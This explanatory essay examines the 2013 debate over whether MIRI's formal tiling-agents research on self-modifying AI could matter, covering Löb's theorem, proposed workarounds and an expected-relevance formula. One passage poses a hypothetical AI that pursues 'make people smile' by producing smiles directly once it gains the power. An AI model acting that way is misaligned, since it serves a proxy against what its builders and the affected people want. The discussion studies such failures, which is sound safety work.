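# Can formal AI safety work on one architecture matter when many architectures are possible?

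## What is the objection, and what research was it aimed at?

Formal work on AI safety states a mathematical model of an AI and proves theorems about it. Its appeal is that researchers can do it before anyone knows how to build the AI, so the results might be ready in time. The relevance objection is that this head start is mostly an illusion, because an advanced AI could take so many forms that a theorem about one of them will probably have no bearing on the AI people end up building.

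Jonah Sinick, a mathematician, raised the objection in June 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. He directed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute until that year. On 6 June, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013) announced a draft of about 20,000 words on research by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. The draft discussed "tiling" agents, which approve the building of successors similar to themselves and with the same goals. It also discussed the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty that a theorem of logic creates for the version of trust used in *Tiling Agents*, where an agent trusts its successors because it can prove that their conclusions will be true.

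### The exchange

Sinick wrote in the comment thread that he had read two pages and wasn't convinced that the problem had "non-negligible relevance to AI safety". Yudkowsky replied that the paper was meant to get a little closer to a rule by which a self-improving AI could judge changes to itself without losing its goals, and was not an AI design. Sinick said his question was about the particular operationalization, meaning the paper's precise version of the vague idea of a self-modifying AI. He asked why anyone should expect that version to resemble anything people would build.

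He illustrated his objection with two alternative stand-ins: the Chinese economy, which is also a powerful process that improves itself, and a chess program that checks which of its rules for evaluating positions lead to more wins and adjusts them. He said he reacted to the tiling paper much as he would to a paper on keeping China's GDP from falling. The comparison didn't bother Yudkowsky. He would be interested in a proof that an economy could build another economy while all prices stayed tied to a constant set of prices on intrinsic goods, and would see it as a new angle on the same problem.

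Sinick then stated the objection in full. His best guess was that there were "so many unrelated potential models for AI", relative to the information people then had, that work on any single one had only a tiny chance of being relevant. He told Yudkowsky that anyone making a compelling case for MIRI's research would have to argue that its model wasn't just one of "e.g. 10^10" distinct models with similar probability of being realized.

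Sinick's wording is more careful than later summaries of it tend to be. He gave ten billion as an example while asking for an argument, not as an estimate. The word "unrelated" matters at least as much as the number, because ten billion designs that shared a few working principles would pose no great problem for somebody studying those principles. The phrase about current information makes this a claim about what people did not know in 2013, so a few years of progress could weaken it even if nobody had made a mistake.

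Neither man made clear whether "model" meant a design for an AI or a way of describing one. The Chinese economy, for example, is a way of describing one. The difference matters because several descriptions can fit the same machine, while only one design can be the first built. If Sinick's ten billion models were descriptions, many of them might be relevant at once. The objection is strongest if he meant designs, and his later comments suggest that he mostly did, since they are about what the first advanced AI would look like inside.

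Yudkowsky anticipated two ways around his conclusion. One was to argue that the stakes are so high that even a tiny chance of relevance justifies the work. The other was to argue that if so many designs are possible, humanity is doomed anyway, so we may as well plan for the case where there are few. He rejected the first because he opposed multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous benefits in real decisions, and the second because he opposed assuming a convenient fact just because the alternative is hopeless. This was honest of him, but it left him no fallback if he lost the argument, which now depended entirely on whether the probability really was tiny.

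Yudkowsky objected that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that no AI research over the previous sixty years could have been useful. Sinick replied that the difference was feedback from experiments, and gave bridges as an example. The first bridge engineers faced trillions of combinations of materials and features, nearly all of which would have collapsed. They succeeded because experiments let them rule out many combinations at once. If a material was too weak for any design, they could discard every combination that included it. Sinick thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities about as broad as a human's, would be developed in the same way. He expected safety research to become much more feasible once people could see roughly what AGI would look like, but he saw no way to start without experiments to narrow the search.

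He based part of this on his impression that AI research had made only a little progress on general intelligence, which he got from three graduate students in machine learning at different elite universities and from the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. This is thin evidence, and he treated it as such. He accepted a summary of his position after amending it to say that there had been some progress, but too little to yield "a known research program with a reasonable chance of success". He added that if he learned otherwise, he would have to reconsider everything and might even come to think MIRI's work was very valuable.

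### Friendly AI, MIRI and the turn to mathematics

In the 2000s and early 2010s, "Friendly AI" meant a highly capable AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way. Self-modification could change those goals, because a machine that can rewrite its own code might rewrite the part that represents them, and a small error there would pass to every later version.

MIRI existed to work on this. Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) describes MIRI's two jobs as making researchers and the public aware of the danger, and starting foundational research on goal systems stable enough for an AI to become very intelligent and still act predictably. The research was newer, as the organisation spent most of its history on strategy, building a community and teaching people to reason better.

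The reasons for the change appear in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of a meeting between MIRI's two leading figures and three outside critics. MIRI (2014) dates the meeting to 27 October 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said he had changed his mind in favour of technical research at the beginning of 2013 because he thought nobody else would do it. He also expected that trying to solve the technical problems would teach him things about strategy that he could never learn by reflection alone, and he had noticed that mathematics attracted stronger thinkers and that universities took it more seriously. Other groups had also taken over the community-building and strategy work.

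Yudkowsky argued more bluntly that MIRI should work on the problem because civilization did not seem to be dealing with it. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* adds that the work was probably "highly serial", meaning that each step has to wait for the one before it, so hiring more people later cannot make up for a late start.

Yudkowsky told the critics that he had never had much hope of approaching some random AGI project thirty years later and handing over results that would make its AI safe. He had in mind people who would have worked with a high level of concern from the start. Sinick's picture, in which MIRI bets on one design and then waits to see what strangers build, therefore doesn't quite match MIRI's plan. This doesn't settle whether MIRI's plan was any more likely to work.

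### What counts as an architecture, and what counts as formal work

An AI's architecture is its overall design, including how it represents the world, how it learns, and how it chooses what to do. (Engineers also use "architecture" for the layout of a neural network's layers and connections, a narrower meaning better called "network architecture.") Muehlhauser explained the idea with autopilot software. An engineer who needs guarantees about how a system will behave picks a very different architecture from one who just wants a problem solved with little effort. He thought the easiest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, and he didn't expect a safety-minded builder to take it.

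Two AIs may share most of their components and still differ in architecture, so the number of "different designs" will depend a good deal on how finely one distinguishes between them. Dario Amodei, one of the three critics and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asked whether MIRI could build a friendly AI using a vision module that Google might sell in ten or twenty years, even if the module worked by opaque statistical learning. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to use it, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the module made no decisions about policy. He was much more pessimistic about taking a finished conglomerate of an AI and trying to fit a safe overall design on top.

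Formal work starts from assumptions and derives what must follow for any system that satisfies them, and only for those systems, whereas an experiment measures what a particular system does. Yudkowsky's favourite illustration was chess. A program that would play perfectly given infinite computing power is very far from one that runs on a real computer, but he argued in his announcement that anybody who couldn't describe even the infinite version must be confused about the game. He conceded there that he couldn't be sure the analogy held for self-modifying AI.

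MIRI worried that waiting to test AI systems would not be enough, because tests cover only the conditions in which people run them. In the October conversation, Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose goal is to make people smile. At first it can do this only by making them happy, and ten thousand trials go well. Then it gains the power to produce smiles directly and stops making people happy, though its goal never changed. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, thought such an AI would be extraordinarily dysfunctional, and Amodei found it strange that its programmers would give such a brittle goal to a machine with such a detailed model of people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the opposite view from MIRI on method. He said that the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI", and that pure theory in 2013 was not. Sinick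 had made a similar point with his bridge example.

### The argument step by step

Put in order, with the unstated steps filled in, Sinick's argument comes to this:

1. Given what anyone now knows, an advanced AI could follow any of a very large number of designs, none of them much more probable than the rest.
2. These designs are unrelated, so safety work on one of them is of little use for another.
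3. MIRI's tiling research concerns one such design, and nobody has given a good reason to think that design more probable than its rivals.
4. Therefore the probability that the research will bear on the AI people build is tiny.
5. The same people and money could go to activities with a better chance of reducing the risk, while safety work on a particular design can wait until it is clearer which design matters.
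6. Therefore MIRI's tiling research is not the best use of those people and that money.

The relevance objection ends at the fourth line. The rest compares ways of spending a budget, and that comparison can fail even if the objection holds, because someone could accept that the chance is tiny and still find nothing better for a few mathematicians to do. Sinick thought there were plenty of better options. He named spreading rationality and concern for global welfare, and training people who had that concern, and he credited Yudkowsky with having already done a lot of this.

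The first line of argument fits poorly with something else Sinick wrote. When pressed to name an alternative, he said that humans are essentially the only known example of general intelligence, so we should expect the first AGI to have an internal structure analogous to a human's, with many interacting specialized modules and no mathematically defined utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are). He wasn't highly confident in this, but he found it much more plausible than models of the paper's type. This implies that MIRI had picked one of the less likely designs, whereas the first line treated all designs as about equally likely. Supporting the new claim depends less on counting possible designs and more on knowledge of AI. Yudkowsky thought Sinick's alternative was a poor guess. He pointed out that some early flying machines had feathers and beaks and did not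 fly very well, and said he would like to send Sinick to read a standard AI textbook.

### Claims it is easily mistaken for

Sinick wrote that a human-like AI could have values at odds with people's, or values that drift over time, and that both dangers were serious. But he doubted that measures against such drift would look anything like MIRI's work. He also thought it fairly probable that the world's elites would manage the arrival of AI well. His advice to wait depends partly on that optimism, so a reader who doesn't share it should give the advice less weight.

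He did not dispute the mathematics either, though other commenters did. One of them questioned a footnote's claim that only a stronger formal system can prove a weaker one consistent, citing Gentzen's proof of the consistency of arithmetic, which uses a system neither stronger nor weaker than the one it proves consistent. Yudkowsky had asked for corrections of this kind, but making all of them would not have answered Sinick's question.

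Sinick wanted to postpone research tied to a particular design, but he was not arguing against starting early in general. Everything on his list of better activities was something to do immediately.

A commenter in the thread who thought he might be one of Sinick's three graduate students made almost the opposite complaint. He found MIRI's model of AGI mostly reasonable, except that it treated self-modification as separate from ordinary learning. But he suspected that most of the problems MIRI was working on were prerequisites for any AI, friendly or not, and that researchers would therefore solve them as a side effect of more fundamental work. On that view, the research is relevant to nearly every design, so MIRI needn't be the one to do it. He still thought it reasonable for MIRI to continue, because a field does well when people with different intuitions pursue different programmes.

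### Steinhardt and the "rational agent"

Steinhardt raised a related complaint at the October meeting. He said that even talking about a "rational agent" makes strong assumptions about what an AI will look like. In economics and AI textbooks, a rational agent is anything that has beliefs and goals and takes the action it expects to serve those goals best. Yudkowsky answered that the assumptions were mainstream and that a critic should present an alternative framework.

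Karnofsky had noticed the same thing. After a long argument about how to specify an AI's values, he asked whether everyone was assuming that people would give the AI a utility function and then tell it to maximize that function. Steinhardt agreed that they had been assuming this, though he said he had tried to pick topics that didn't depend on it.

This version of the worry doesn't depend on there being a large number of possible architectures. It requires only that all of MIRI's models share one assumption that the eventual AI fails to satisfy. Steinhardt suspected there was such an assumption because, he argued, almost no decision in a human brain comes from a single localized source. He objected to examples in which one small policy-making algorithm works ten thousand times and then ruins everything.

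Yudkowsky's demand for an alternative is fair as a rule of research, because nobody can work inside a framework that doesn't exist, but it is weaker as a rebuttal. In June he had likewise asked Sinick to name one of the other points in Sinick's space of ten billion, when Sinick's whole position was that people in 2013 didn't yet know enough to describe most of them. The critics in October also had a candidate. Karnofsky had long argued for an AI that works like Google Maps, which computes a route and leaves the driving to a person, and Steinhardt sketched a system that would turn an English question into symbolic form and answer it from a large database. Neither seems to need goals of its own in the world. Yudkowsky replied that an AI without goals might be possible but would take some fifty years longer to develop than a friendly one, because it could not help to design itself. That is a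 forecast about which design comes first, so it won't reassure a critic who doubts that anybody can make such forecasts.

Defenders of MIRI's research had other answers to Sinick. Yudkowsky mainly argued that mathematical ideas generalise, so a researcher can learn something useful about the correct design without first finding it among ten billion. Another answer was that people who care about safety can choose the design instead of guessing it. A third was that the work has indirect value even if its model is wrong, because it turns a vague worry into a problem that people can state and try to solve.

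## What did the tiling-agents research assume about an AI, and what did it prove?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied an agent that acts only on proof. It reasons in a formal system T, which is a fixed list of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements from them. It has a goal G, which any course of events either satisfies or doesn't. It may take an action b only after proving in T that doing b leads to G:

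T ⊢ (b → G)

Here ⊢ means "proves" and the arrow means "if … then". One of the agent's possible actions is to build another agent. The draft treats self-modification as a special case in which the new agent runs on the old one's hardware and replaces it.

Suppose such an agent controls the outflow valve of a reservoir, and G is "the reservoir never overflows". The agent knows exactly how the reservoir and the weather behave, because the draft starts with a fully known, deterministic world. But calculating good valve settings takes it too long, so it considers building a faster agent that follows the same rule. (Every agent in this example can prove that leaving the valve wide open is safe, so none of them runs out of permitted actions.)

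To build the faster agent, the first one needs a proof that doing so leads to G. It has to argue from the rule the successor follows, because working out every setting the successor will choose would defeat the purpose of building a faster agent. In the draft, the Vingean principle is the requirement that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular actions.

### Why demand proof at all?

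Engineers usually trust a new version of a program because it passes tests. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explained why he wanted stronger assurance for an AI that rewrites itself many times. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of ruining the AI's goals, a million changes would have about a 63% chance of ruining them, and a billion would almost certainly do so. Proofs don't accumulate risk in this way, because if the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true, however many changes the AI makes. Yudkowsky also expected the early changes to happen inside a computer chip, which is orderly enough for axioms to describe well.

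Much here depends on the axioms being true. An AI could prove that a change preserves G and still do harm because G, as written, was not what its builders wanted. The argument from accumulated risk also assumes that nobody catches and reverses a bad change before the next one.

Yudkowsky told Sinick that he was not proposing an AI design. He and Herreshoff used first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, because logicians had already developed tools for using it to reason about itself, though he thought it was a poor way to represent most of the world outside a chip. Requiring proof had a precedent in AI research, the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. As *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) recounts, the machine rewrites any part of its own code once it has found a proof in favour of the change.

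### Löb's theorem

The successor will act only on what it has proved, so the first agent needs to establish that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this hard, even if both agents use the same system T.

Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in T". A system that can do arithmetic can express such statements about itself, because one can encode proofs as numbers. Löb's theorem is:

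If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

Löb showed that T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ" only when T also proves φ. This is surprising because the statement seems so weak that one would expect T to prove it for every φ.

The proof needs three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- Necessitation: if T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable.
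- Axiom K: T proves that if "A → B" and A are both provable, so is B.
- Axiom 4: T proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". In symbols, T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). Now assume, as the theorem does, that T ⊢ (□φ → φ), and reason inside T:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "□L → φ" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
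2. By Axiom 4, □L is also provable.
3. By Axiom K, φ is therefore provable. So □L → □φ.
4. The assumption says that □φ → φ, so □L → φ.
5. But "□L → φ" is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. By Necessitation, T proves □L. Together with step 4, this gives φ.

Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove that all of its own proofs are sound. A system that did would prove that if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1. By the theorem, it would then also prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

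### How this stops an agent from approving its successor

The first agent can read its successor's code, so it can begin the argument without trouble. Let c stand for any valve setting:

1. The successor will choose c only if it has a proof in T that c leads to G.
2. So whichever setting it chooses, □(c → G) will be true.
3. To conclude that the reservoir is safe, the first agent needs □(c → G) → (c → G) for every setting the successor might choose.
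4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for settings that T can already prove safe.

The first agent could check each setting for safety itself, but then it would be doing the successor's job. It also can't dismiss the remaining settings on the grounds that the successor will never choose them, because it would have to prove that T contains no proof of their safety. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that T doesn't prove some statement would also prove that T is consistent, and T cannot prove its own consistency.

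*The Self-Improvement Problem* calls the two ways this can go wrong inconsistency and conservatism. If the designers add an axiom saying that T's proofs are sound, T becomes inconsistent and will prove any setting safe, including one that floods the valley. If they leave it out, the agent rejects even an exact copy of itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the agent can't even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before any modification.

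If T's axioms are true, the successor is still safe. A person watching can conclude this by assuming that T is sound, an assumption that isn't available to the agent reasoning inside T.

### Three generations

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, plus a description of the reservoir. T₁ adds to T₀ the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ, and T₂ extends T₁ in the same way.

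Suppose Agent 2, which uses T₂, could build Agent 1, which uses T₁. Agent 1 will choose a setting only if it has a proof in T₁ that the setting is safe. T₂ has an axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, so Agent 2 can conclude that the setting will be safe without knowing what it is. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Agent 2 is using T₂ to reason about proofs in T₁. The argument also covers anything Agent 1 builds, since building is an action and needs a proof like any other.

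Agent 1 can approve Agent 0, which uses T₀, for the same reason. Agent 0 can still operate the valve, but it has no axiom that lets it trust a system as strong as its own. It could hand over to an agent that uses only a limited part of arithmetic, but that would only prolong the decline. Each agent can also prove less than the one that built it, which is the reverse of what self-improvement is supposed to achieve. For example, Agent 2 can prove that T₁ is consistent, but Agent 1 can't.

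This might not matter much in practice. A designer could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, which is hardly more difficult to define than T₂ and allows a billion handovers. Many of the theorems lost as the systems get weaker are about the consistency of formal systems, and an agent running a reservoir may never need one. The designer would still have to fix the number of handovers in advance, and every agent would have to refuse a successor that used stronger mathematics, however useful it was. These are inconveniences, and they don't show that stable self-modification is impossible. The obstacle is more troubling as a sign that nobody could say, even in an idealised case, what makes trust in one's own reasoning justified.

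### The workarounds and what is wrong with them

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote in their abstract that they showed how to avoid the obstacle by technical methods but only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes the two constructions they gave, in which an endless series of agents can each justify activating the next, and none falls below a strength set at the start.

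One construction relies on ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory. Most mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, but Peano arithmetic can't prove it. In simplified form, agent number n uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that if none of the first n possible proofs in ZFC ends in a contradiction, then the system used by agent n + 1 is consistent. Agent n can check those n proofs by computation, so it can prove that its successor's system is consistent.

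For a goal like "the reservoir never overflows", consistency is enough. Suppose the successor proved a setting safe and the reservoir overflowed anyway. Its system could also prove the overflow by calculating events up to that day, so it would be inconsistent.

This works only because the agents can't prove that the check will succeed for every n. If a designer also gave them all the axiom that ZFC is consistent, all their systems would become inconsistent. This isn't a very attractive foundation for trust, because the agents can trust each other only while they remain unable to accept an axiom that most mathematicians believe and that has nothing to do with reservoirs.

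Benja Fallenstein came up with the other construction, parametric polymorphism. MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013) introduces her as a researcher at Bristol University who had attended two of MIRI's workshops. All the agents use the same system, which contains a symbol κ for some unspecified whole number. Under the extra axioms, if κ is greater than zero and the system proves a statement about κ, that statement is also true of κ − 1.

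Each agent's goal is now to keep the reservoir from overflowing for κ days. Suppose the first agent controls the valve today and its successor takes over tomorrow. The successor will act only on proofs that the reservoir is safe for κ days starting tomorrow. From such a proof, the first agent may conclude only that the reservoir is safe for κ − 1 days starting tomorrow, but adding today gives the κ days its own goal requires. Löb's argument fails because it requires the first agent to infer exactly what the successor proved, and the axioms allow it to infer only a slightly weaker statement.

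The drawback is that the agents protect the reservoir for only κ days. They also can't prove that κ is greater than zero. If they could, they could trust every proof about matters that don't involve κ, and Löb's theorem would make their system inconsistent. So each agent has to allow for the possibility that the protected period has already ended. In comments on a 2016 review by Open Philanthropy, MIRI noted that this construction had since gone through peer review and appeared at a conference on AGI, which supports the mathematics but doesn't remove this limitation.

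*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* instead suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to accept the second one's judgement that a particular action has a justification, which is an easier kind of trust to formalise. This could mean forbidding a self-modifying AI to rewrite certain parts of its code. That gives up some of the freedom the draft was meant to model, although a cautious builder might want the restriction anyway.

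Yudkowsky considered the later chapters more important than the ones about Löb. The draft extends its agents to deterministic worlds that they know only in part, and very crudely to worlds with probabilities. Probabilities are a problem because reasoning with them is not monotonic. The next piece of evidence can sharply lower a probability of 99.9%, while a valid proof stays valid however much the agent learns.

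An AI could have one part that suggests actions by any method and another that checks them. A sound checker that requires proofs won't approve a bad action even if the suggester is biased, but a biased suggester can mislead a checker that relies on probabilities by selecting evidence that makes a bad action look good.

Another problem is that agents with limited computing power can't find the best possible action, and an agent that settles for any good-enough action might approve a barely adequate successor. Yudkowsky said the draft didn't even partly solve either problem.

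### Which assumptions does the obstacle need?

The draft makes at least five assumptions about an AI, some more important than others. The table compares them with a reinforcement learner, a large language model and a human. A reinforcement learner learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high reward. A large language model learns to predict text and usually gets further training to follow instructions.

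| Assumption | Does the obstacle need it? | Reinforcement learner | Large language model | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice by proof | Yes | No | No, though it can write proofs | No |
| Explicit goal | Only some property to guarantee | As a reward during training | As text in its instructions | Rarely |
| Self-modification | No | It learns, but doesn't assess the changes | Not in ordinary use | Only to a small degree |
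| Successors built on purpose | It needs a judgement about a future reasoner, which could be the agent itself | Not usually | Sometimes, when people have it write code for new models | Yes, but without proof |
| World described in logic | No, but most of the draft's positive results do | No | No | Only in fields like mathematics |

The most important assumption is that the agent chooses its actions by proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong had no positive result to replace it, but they sketch some for agents that maximise expected utility.

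The same problem can also affect agents that don't prove theorems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* applies the argument to standard logics of knowledge and belief, which researchers use to model agents in economics, computer science and philosophy. Even an agent that has never written a formal proof will contradict itself if its beliefs satisfy the three Löb conditions, it can form self-referring sentences, and it believes its own beliefs are true. But these conditions are demanding. One of them, Axiom K, requires an agent to believe everything that follows from its beliefs, which no person or language model does. The result therefore extends beyond the draft's agent, but mostly to other idealised agents.

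The problem doesn't depend much on the agent having an explicit goal. The first agent would face it even if it only had to verify that its successor would never delete a certain file.

Self-modification isn't needed either, though it appears in the title, because an agent that builds a separate machine and leaves itself unchanged needs the same proof. This makes one dispute in the June 2013 thread less important than it seemed. Some commenters said that any agent that takes in information is modifying itself, while others wanted to apply the term only to machines that change their own rules. One commenter asked why the obstacle wouldn't stop a person from upgrading the computer she uses to forecast the weather. It doesn't stop her because she only needs to expect the upgraded computer to do better, and doesn't ask for a proof that everything it concludes will be true.

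A language model could satisfy most of the list if engineers put it inside a larger system that accepted a new version only with a formal proof of safety, but they don't have to build it that way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), published thirteen years after the tiling-agents work, still treats the Löbian obstacle as a limit on self-improving systems. It proposes replacing exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Designers can avoid running directly into the obstacle by requiring less than proof.

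### Steinhardt's criticism

Steinhardt disputed the importance of the obstacle in late 2013, in the discussion of Muehlhauser's post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. He thought MIRI had not considered the problem concretely enough, and he gave two counterexamples. First, people predict their own future behaviour reasonably well despite Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AIs should be different. Second, computer scientists routinely prove things about programs, even though no method can settle such questions for every program.

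The example of program analysis doesn't refute MIRI's argument. Fallenstein replied that the obstacle had nothing to do with questions that no general method can settle. An agent might be able to check many useful programs and still be unable to conclude "my successor acts only on proofs, so its actions will be safe", because that step requires it to trust its own proof system.

Steinhardt's concrete alternative was more successful. An AI replacing its decision procedure can choose a replacement that is easy to check. It could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of regions, list every possible transition between them, and verify the replacement on this simplified model. This avoids Löb's theorem because the AI examines what the new procedure does and never relies on that procedure's own proofs. Steinhardt also suggested requiring a proof of safety with every proposed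 change.

Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work began with requiring a proof. She argued that the first AI in a long series can't check the millionth in detail, because much cleverer machines will have designed it on principles the first AI doesn't understand. The first AI has to reason that each AI builds only safe successors, so the millionth will be safe too. She pointed out that Steinhardt reasoned this way himself when he expected an AI that demanded proofs to stay safe. The obstacle therefore concerns successors that the AI can't follow in detail, since Steinhardt's method handles the others. Whether anyone should let an AI build successors it can't follow is a separate question, and a builder who wouldn't could manage quite well with Steinhardt's tools.

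The comparison with humans was harder for MIRI's defenders to answer. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the obstacle, but she doubted that it is reliable enough. She imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping his values. The emulation would either rely on careful human judgement and end up with different values or a broken mind, or realise how much confidence each change required and stop. Formal proof was the only way she knew to reach that confidence for most of the changes.

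This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument conditional. Löb's theorem now shows that an intelligent machine will have trouble trusting itself if it needs a level of reliability that only proof can provide, and Fallenstein supported that condition with a thought experiment. She acknowledged that she could describe toy models that meet the obstacle but not a real-world self-rewriting AGI that does, since she couldn't describe any real-world AGI. She suggested that she and Steinhardt really disagreed about whether some form of reasoning might be more like a human's, escape Löb's theorem and still be safe enough. Steinhardt said this was essentially right, but neither of them had evidence that could settle the question.

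Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI on a probabilistic approach to self-trust, defended the research without claiming that AIs would meet the obstacle. He said no known formal framework captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People seem to reason this way, so there is probably something to discover, and their success doesn't explain how they do it. Another commenter asked why this mattered, since an AI could predict itself with the same rough methods that people use. That is a fair reply to the claim that the obstacle will block AI development, but Christiano claimed only that there was something here that nobody understood.

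MIRI's later position was closer to Christiano's than to Fallenstein's. The 2016 reviewers thought MIRI believed that robust reasoning in practice would resemble logical reasoning, so any obstacle to proofs would also block practical reasoners. MIRI replied that the systems it had in mind needn't resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do. Fallenstein had agreed that humans don't run into the obstacle, so MIRI's reply makes it harder to argue that the theorem applies directly to a future AI.

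## Does a large number of possible designs make any one piece of work almost certainly irrelevant?

Suppose an advanced AI could follow any of ten billion designs. Giving each design a one in ten billion chance of being used assumes that all of them are equally likely. Giving work on one design the same chance of being relevant also assumes that the work applies to no other design. Writing the argument as a formula makes these assumptions easier to see.

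Suppose researchers work on a model m. For each design i that the first advanced AI might follow, let p(i) be the probability that people build it. Let t(m, i) be the transfer from m to i, meaning the share of the work's value that remains if i is the design they build. Transfer is 1 if all the value survives and 0 if none does. The expected relevance of the work is

R(m) = Σ p(i) × t(m, i)

where the sum runs over every design i.

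Suppose there are three possible designs, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and researchers study C, the least likely. If 40% of the value of their work would carry over to B and 10% to A, its relevance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.37. Nearly half of that comes from designs they never studied. These numbers, like all the others put into the formula below, are illustrations, because nobody has measured the probabilities or the share of value that carries over for AI designs.

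Sinick discussed the probability that work would be relevant, as though relevance were all or nothing. The formula also covers partly relevant work, so a result of 0.005 might mean a 1% chance that the work keeps half its value.

### Thin probabilities and no transfer

Sinick's conclusion requires R(m) to be tiny. He gets this by assuming that probability is spread thinly over the designs and that transfer is close to zero unless people build the exact design the researchers studied. With ten billion equally likely designs and no transfer between them, R(m) is 10⁻¹⁰.

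Neither premise is enough on its own. If there are ten billion designs but 1% of the work's value carries over to each of them, relevance rises to about 0.01, a hundred million times higher. If no value carries over but the studied design has a probability of 0.3, relevance is 0.3.

For N equally likely designs, the formula simplifies to

R = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) × (average transfer to the other designs)

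As the number of possible designs, N, grows, 1/N approaches zero and relevance approaches the average transfer. Once there are a few thousand designs, adding more makes hardly any difference unless the average transfer is also tiny. So a critic who proved that there were ten billion possible designs rather than a million would have shown very little about the relevance of MIRI's research.

Suppose the assumptions behind a theorem hold in one design in a hundred, and half the theorem's value carries over to those designs. The theorem's relevance is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, whether it covers ten designs out of a thousand or a hundred million out of ten billion.

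Or suppose that the studied design belongs to a family with a total probability of 0.4, and that transfer within the family is 0.5. Relevance is then at least 0.2, and any transfer to designs outside the family would add to it. This can hold even if every individual design is very unlikely, since the family could contain four billion designs with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ each.

| Illustrative assumptions | Relevance with a million designs | With ten billion | With ten trillion |
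|---|---|---|---|
| All equally likely, no transfer | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ |
| All equally likely, 1% fit the assumptions, half the value carries over to those | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| One family has probability 0.4, with transfer of 0.5 inside it | At least 0.2 | At least 0.2 | At least 0.2 |

Yudkowsky suspected that the missing premise was about transfer. He told Sinick that his position would make sense if mathematical ideas never generalised from one architecture to another, but Yudkowsky thought this premise so plainly wrong that he was reluctant to attribute it to Sinick. He said that research was not a matter of "guessing the one true password out of 10^10 tries". A nearly correct password is useless, just as work on one architecture would be useless for any other if ideas never transferred.

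Sinick didn't hold that view. He later explained that he was asking only whether MIRI's model was "in the right ballpark", not whether it was exactly right. This is a significant concession, because if a model in the right ballpark is good enough, the probability that matters is that of the whole ballpark. Ten billion would then have to be the number of ballparks rather than the number of individual designs.

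Sinick's bridge example supports the same conclusion, because ruling out one weak material ruled out every combination that included it. Such a finding is possible even when the number of designs is huge, though Sinick doubted that anyone could reach one without experiments.

The formula so far assumes that transfer is never negative, so work on the wrong design is at worst useless. Aaronson doubted this. He had written that the uncertainties about friendly AI were so great that nobody could say with confidence whether research done today would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Yudkowsky thought this worry was overstated for most kinds of research, and asked whether work on a famous open problem in Aaronson's own field was as likely to reduce people's understanding of it as to increase it. Sinick sided with Yudkowsky and thought MIRI's research had positive expected value, though less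 than the best alternatives.

### How many designs are there?

The answer depends on when a variation on a design counts as a new design. Suppose researchers are studying one of ten equally likely designs, and engineers could build that design in a thousand slightly different ways, perhaps by varying the size of its memory. Counting each variation separately would raise the number of designs from 10 to 1,009, but the studied design would be just as likely as before.

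If the probabilities are assigned correctly, relevance doesn't change either. The thousand variants share the original probability of 0.1, so each has a probability of 0.0001. Work on any one of them carries over almost perfectly to the rest, so its relevance is still about 1,000 × 0.0001 × 1 = 0.1.

Treating the longer list like the original one can lead to mistakes in either direction. Someone who assumes that work on one entry doesn't transfer to any other will get a relevance of 0.0001, which is a thousand times too low. Someone who assumes that all 1,009 entries are equally likely will overestimate the relevance, because this gives the studied design a probability of over 99%, counting all its variants, and lowers each of the other nine from 10% to about 0.1%.

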